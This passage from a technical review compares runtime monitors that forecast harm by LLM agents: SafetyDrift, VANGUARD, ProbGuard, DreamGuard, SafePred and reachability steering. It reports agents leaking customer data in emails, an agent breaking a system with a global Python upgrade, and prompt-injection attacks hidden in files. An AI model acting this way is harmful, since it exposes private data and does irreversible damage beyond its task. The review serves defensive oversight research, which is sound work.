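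ReGuard has no formal guarantee, and it needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm. Such a simulator is easy to build for driving and shopping carts, but not for a company's whole computer system.

### Counting how recorded runs went wrong

Where there is no such simulator, designers can learn from recorded runs. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) does this for data leaks. In the paper's example, someone asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads emails that contain personal details, saves them to a file and emails the result. Each step looks reasonable, but the email contains raw customer data.

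In this scheme, an agent's state consists of the most sensitive data it has accessed (five levels), the most powerful tool it has used (four levels) and how reversible its actions are (three levels). Twelve rules assign each of the 60 combinations to one of five risk levels. An agent that has only read sensitive data is at "mild", one that has read passwords is at "elevated", and one that has read passwords and run code is at "critical". An agent is at "violated" if it has accessed sensitive data and done something irreversible over the network.

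Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment, which produced 357 runs with an average length of 8.3 steps. From 285 of these runs they estimated the chance of moving between levels in one step:

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
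| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

This is an absorbing Markov chain, so the earlier matrix calculation gives the risk over several steps. Within five steps, the chance of a violation is 46.3% from "mild" but only 29.5% from "critical". We can check the second figure by hand because an agent at "critical" avoids a violation for five steps with probability 0.93⁵, or about 70%.

The lower level is more dangerous because the chain mixes different kinds of work. Agents at "mild" were often writing to clients or colleagues, and every run of that kind ended in a violation. Agents at "critical" were doing all kinds of tasks, including many in which violations were rare. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain for each type of task.

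| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Risk within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | below 5% |
| Fixing code | 67 | 2 | below 5% |

The monitor works out the new state for each action the agent proposes, looks up the five-step risk for that type of task and raises an alarm if the risk is above a threshold. The lookup takes less than a microsecond. On the 72 held-out runs, the monitor detected 36 of 38 violations and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. The alarm came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step separately detected 20 of the 38 violations and raised 13 false alarms.

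A much simpler rule that flags every communication and data-handling run, and nothing else, might do as well as the monitor. If the test runs have the same mix as the whole collection, this rule also detects 36 of 38 violations and raises 4 false alarms. The type of task could therefore account for all of the monitor's success at telling safe runs from unsafe ones. The paper's comparison does not include such a rule.

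Some of the violations may not be harmful either. The monitor checks which tool the agent used but not what it wrote, so an email counts as a violation even if the agent removed all the private details first. For an agent whose task is to write to clients, an alarm at the "mild" level may mostly interrupt ordinary work.

### Does every unsupervised agent eventually cause harm?

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety, because the chain reaches "violated" with probability 1 from every level. This follows from how they built the model. They assume that risk levels never fall, since an agent can't undo having read a password. Every level below the top also has some chance of leading to a higher one, so an agent that keeps going must eventually reach the top.

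The assumption is reasonable for data that an agent has seen, but less reasonable for risk, which can fall. If someone changes the password, the agent's knowledge of the old one becomes harmless. An agent may also start its next task with an empty memory and fewer permissions.

Even if the levels could fall, a violation would still be certain in the end, as long as the agent can reach one from every state and the chances per step stay fixed. The model lacks a state for a finished task, from which no violation can follow. If it had one, and an agent at "critical" had a 7% chance of a violation and a 20% chance of finishing at each step, about 26% of runs (7/27) would end in a violation.

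Only 186 of the 357 recorded runs ended in a violation, and 151 of the 157 runs in system administration and code fixing finished without one. Dhodapkar and Pishori caution that the result that a violation is eventually certain applies to agents that run indefinitely, and they recommend using the risk of a violation within the expected length of a task. The result is still a useful warning about an agent that keeps its memory and permissions for months.

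### Forecasting the rest of the run before judging it

A fixed list of risk levels can't represent a danger its designers didn't think of. In Xiong and colleagues' example from the first section, an agent was about to update a graphics driver that an earlier job depended on. Rating the agent's data access or tool use would not reveal that danger. The researchers train a language model to write down what will probably happen next and then judge it.

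The JANUS method produces a guard called VANGUARD, built from the model Qwen3-8B. At each step, VANGUARD reads the user's instruction and the run so far, then writes a short paragraph on the agent's likely next actions. It then reads the paragraph together with the run and chooses the label "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe", and the run stops only if the label is "unsafe".

The training data came from simulated runs in which one language model acted as the agent and another made up the tools' responses, so no real system was at risk. The runs covered harmful requests from users, malicious instructions hidden in files or emails, and the agent's own mistakes. Xiong and colleagues cut the runs at important decisions. GPT-5.5 then labelled the part before each cut and summarised the part after it, which produced 75,180 examples.

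For each example, the model writes eight forecasts and makes eight judgements from each. A judgement earns a reward for the right label and, to a small extent, for the right format. A forecast earns

reward = (1 − λ) × similarity to what really happened + λ × average reward of its judgements

with λ = 0.5. Suppose a forecast has a similarity of 0.6 and its judgements earn 0.8 on average. Its reward is then 0.7. The update makes forecasts with above-average rewards more likely. A forecast therefore has to be accurate and also include the details that help a judge.

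The table shows the share of harmful test cases that succeeded on four benchmarks, with an agent based on Qwen3-32B.

| Benchmark | No guard | Qwen3-8B without the training | Best of six other guards | VANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 6.6% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 12.8% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 7.5% |

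The improvement is largest on LPS-Bench, which tests for harm that arises late in a plan. It is small on AgentDojo, where the danger is usually a hidden instruction that a guard can recognise when the agent reads it.

AgentDojo also has 97 harmless tasks. The agent completed 68.0% of them both with VANGUARD and without any guard, but only 58.8% with the untrained Qwen3-8B as the guard. When Xiong and colleagues removed the forecast and had VANGUARD judge directly, completion fell to 55.7%, and the average success rate of attacks on three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 12.3%. The forecasts therefore reduced both needless stops and successful attacks. When the true continuation replaced the forecast, 5.2% of attacks still succeeded, so the guard would miss some attacks even with perfect forecasts.

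They then limited the guard to the first part of each run. The table gives averages over the same three benchmarks, on which 43.2% of attacks succeed without a guard.

| Part of the run the guard could read | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 28.0% |
| First half | 17.5% |
| First three quarters | 12.1% |
| All of it | 7.2% |

The guard prevents only about two fifths as many attacks with the first quarter of a run as with the whole run, so much of its protection comes from evidence that appears later. On LPS-Bench alone, half of the attacks still succeed when the guard has only the first quarter, and one of the other guards does better.

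The three labels also limit how early VANGUARD acts. Many early signs are ambiguous, and the guard is trained to label these "potentially unsafe" and let the agent continue. A designer could have a person review these runs instead, but the tests don't show how many turn out to be harmless. Xiong and colleagues also trained each version of the guard only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

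### Other forecasts and their costs

*PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) also fits a Markov chain to recorded runs, but its states are defined by yes-or-no conditions that an expert chooses for the task. For a household robot, these conditions could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The monitor calculates the probability that the robot will stay safe from now on and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

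In tests with GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home, 40.6% of runs without the monitor became unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. Stopping the agent whenever the monitor's estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but only 10.4% of runs completed the task. When the monitor instead described the danger to the agent and let it choose again, 14.1% of runs became unsafe and 47.7% completed the task. Telling the agent why an action is dangerous is therefore a much more useful fallback here than stopping it, although it prevents less harm.

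The same monitor also tracked a simulated self-driving car, which did not use a language model, in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. The threshold is again the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe.

| Threshold | Average warning time, by scenario | Safe runs that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
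| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

The monitor that gave the longest warning, 38.66 s, also raised an alarm in every safe run, so its alarms don't distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. The lowest threshold had no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios it gave less than a second of warning before the violation. The calculation alone takes about 0.1 s, so a warning of 0.01 s comes too late.

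Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 runs, but by their analysis, even the weaker of the two guarantees they consider for the driving chains would require 185 to 1,016 runs. In the home, the monitor can store the answers in advance and needs less than 50 ms per decision.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, avoid hand-chosen states. A small recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the run and updates it at every step, predicts how the summary will change after the proposed action. From this prediction it derives one score for immediate harm and another for harm that is building up. To learn the second score, the network gets a target of 1 for a harmful step and, for a step *n* steps earlier, a target of

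exp(−(n − 1)/ρ)

up to a maximum distance. With ρ = 2, for example, the target is 1 one step before the harm, 0.37 three steps before and 0.14 five steps before. The network thus learns to raise its estimate gradually as harm approaches.

A DreamGuard check takes 25 ms on average, regardless of the run's length. DreamGuard stepped in before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs where the risk built up over time. This figure includes alarms raised only one step ahead, so it doesn't measure how much time was left to react. In a test with running agents, Lin and colleagues report that DreamGuard achieved a safety rate of 72.9% while keeping 90.4% of task utility.

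*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to forecast the effects of an agent's actions. In the paper's example, an agent upgrades the Python programming language for a whole computer to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that depend on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. For each action the agent considers, the model predicts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for instance by creating a problem that nobody can undo. If the risk is too high, the agent receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes a different action.

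Chen and colleagues forecast the long run only in general terms rather than simulating many steps ahead, because errors would accumulate and an attacker can change the situation at any time. They report safety above 97.6% on two benchmarks and up to 21.4% better task performance than guards that judge only the present action. The 21.4% figure comes from a benchmark on which they class every attack as a short-term risk, so it is not evidence that long-range forecasting helps. Each forecast needs a call to a language model, and Lin and colleagues write that guards of this type often add several seconds per step.

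In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025), Karnik and Bansal apply reachability to text generation. They treat a language model's internal representation as the state and each generated token as a step, then steer the model away from states that lead to harmful text. Because the forecast covers only the text, this method can stop a model from writing something harmful, but not from attaching a confidential file to a polite email.

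### Whether the warning comes in time

The *warning lead time* is the number of steps or seconds between the first alarm and the harm. It differs from the reaction margin because the last safe moment can be much earlier than the harm. In the shop, an alarm after the first wrong removal comes four steps before checkout but is already too late. For a confidential email, the last safe moment is just before the agent sends it, so a guard that checks each action before it runs can prevent the leak with no lead time.

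| Test | Lead time | False alarms | Could the harm still be prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard, driving | Not reported | 1% of recoverable actions | Often, in simulation |
| SafetyDrift | 3.7 steps on average | 11.8% of safe runs | Not tested |
| VANGUARD | Not reported in steps | Only indirectly, from completed tasks | Usually, by ending the run |
| ProbGuard, home | Not reported | Only indirectly, from completed tasks | Usually, at a cost in completed tasks |
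| ProbGuard, driving, threshold 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 s | None | Not tested |

SafetyDrift's warning would rarely give a person enough time to react. If each step takes five seconds, a lead time of 3.7 steps lasts less than 20 seconds, and an overseer busy with something else may need minutes or hours. The agent could pause after each alarm until somebody responds. The lead time would then matter much less, but every false alarm would interrupt useful work.

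How often that happens depends on how rare violations are. More than half of SafetyDrift's test runs contained one. Suppose instead that only ten of a company's 1,000 daily runs would end in a violation. At the error rates from the test, the monitor would detect nine or ten of them and raise about 117 false alarms, so only one alarm in 13 would be real. Using the figures from the section on waiting, acting on such alarms is worthwhile only if late action works less than about 90% of the time. Blocking an email just before the agent sends it should work more often than that if the guard can recognise confidential content. Early alarms are more useful when the harmful step is hard to recognise, or when stopping halfway does damage.

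The tests also show little about how well the methods would work in new situations. ReGuard was trained and tested on a track whose two obstacles never moved. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran each task about nine times and divided the runs at random within each type of task, so the monitor had probably already seen most of the test tasks. Wang and Wei fitted a separate chain to each scenario. VANGUARD's benchmarks are a better test because they come from other research groups, although Xiong and colleagues drew on three of them when choosing which risks to simulate.

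All the tests in the table used simulated environments, and most of the language models were small or are now old. These limits matter most for the Markov chains, because their probabilities depend on the agent's habits as well as its surroundings. A newer model may read fewer files than it needs to, or find routes to a violation that no recorded run contains. Dhodapkar and Pishori repeated 20 of their tasks with the smaller Claude Haiku and found almost the same chance of moving from "mild" to "violated" (11.6% compared with 11.9%), but the comparison covered 19 runs and two models from the same company.
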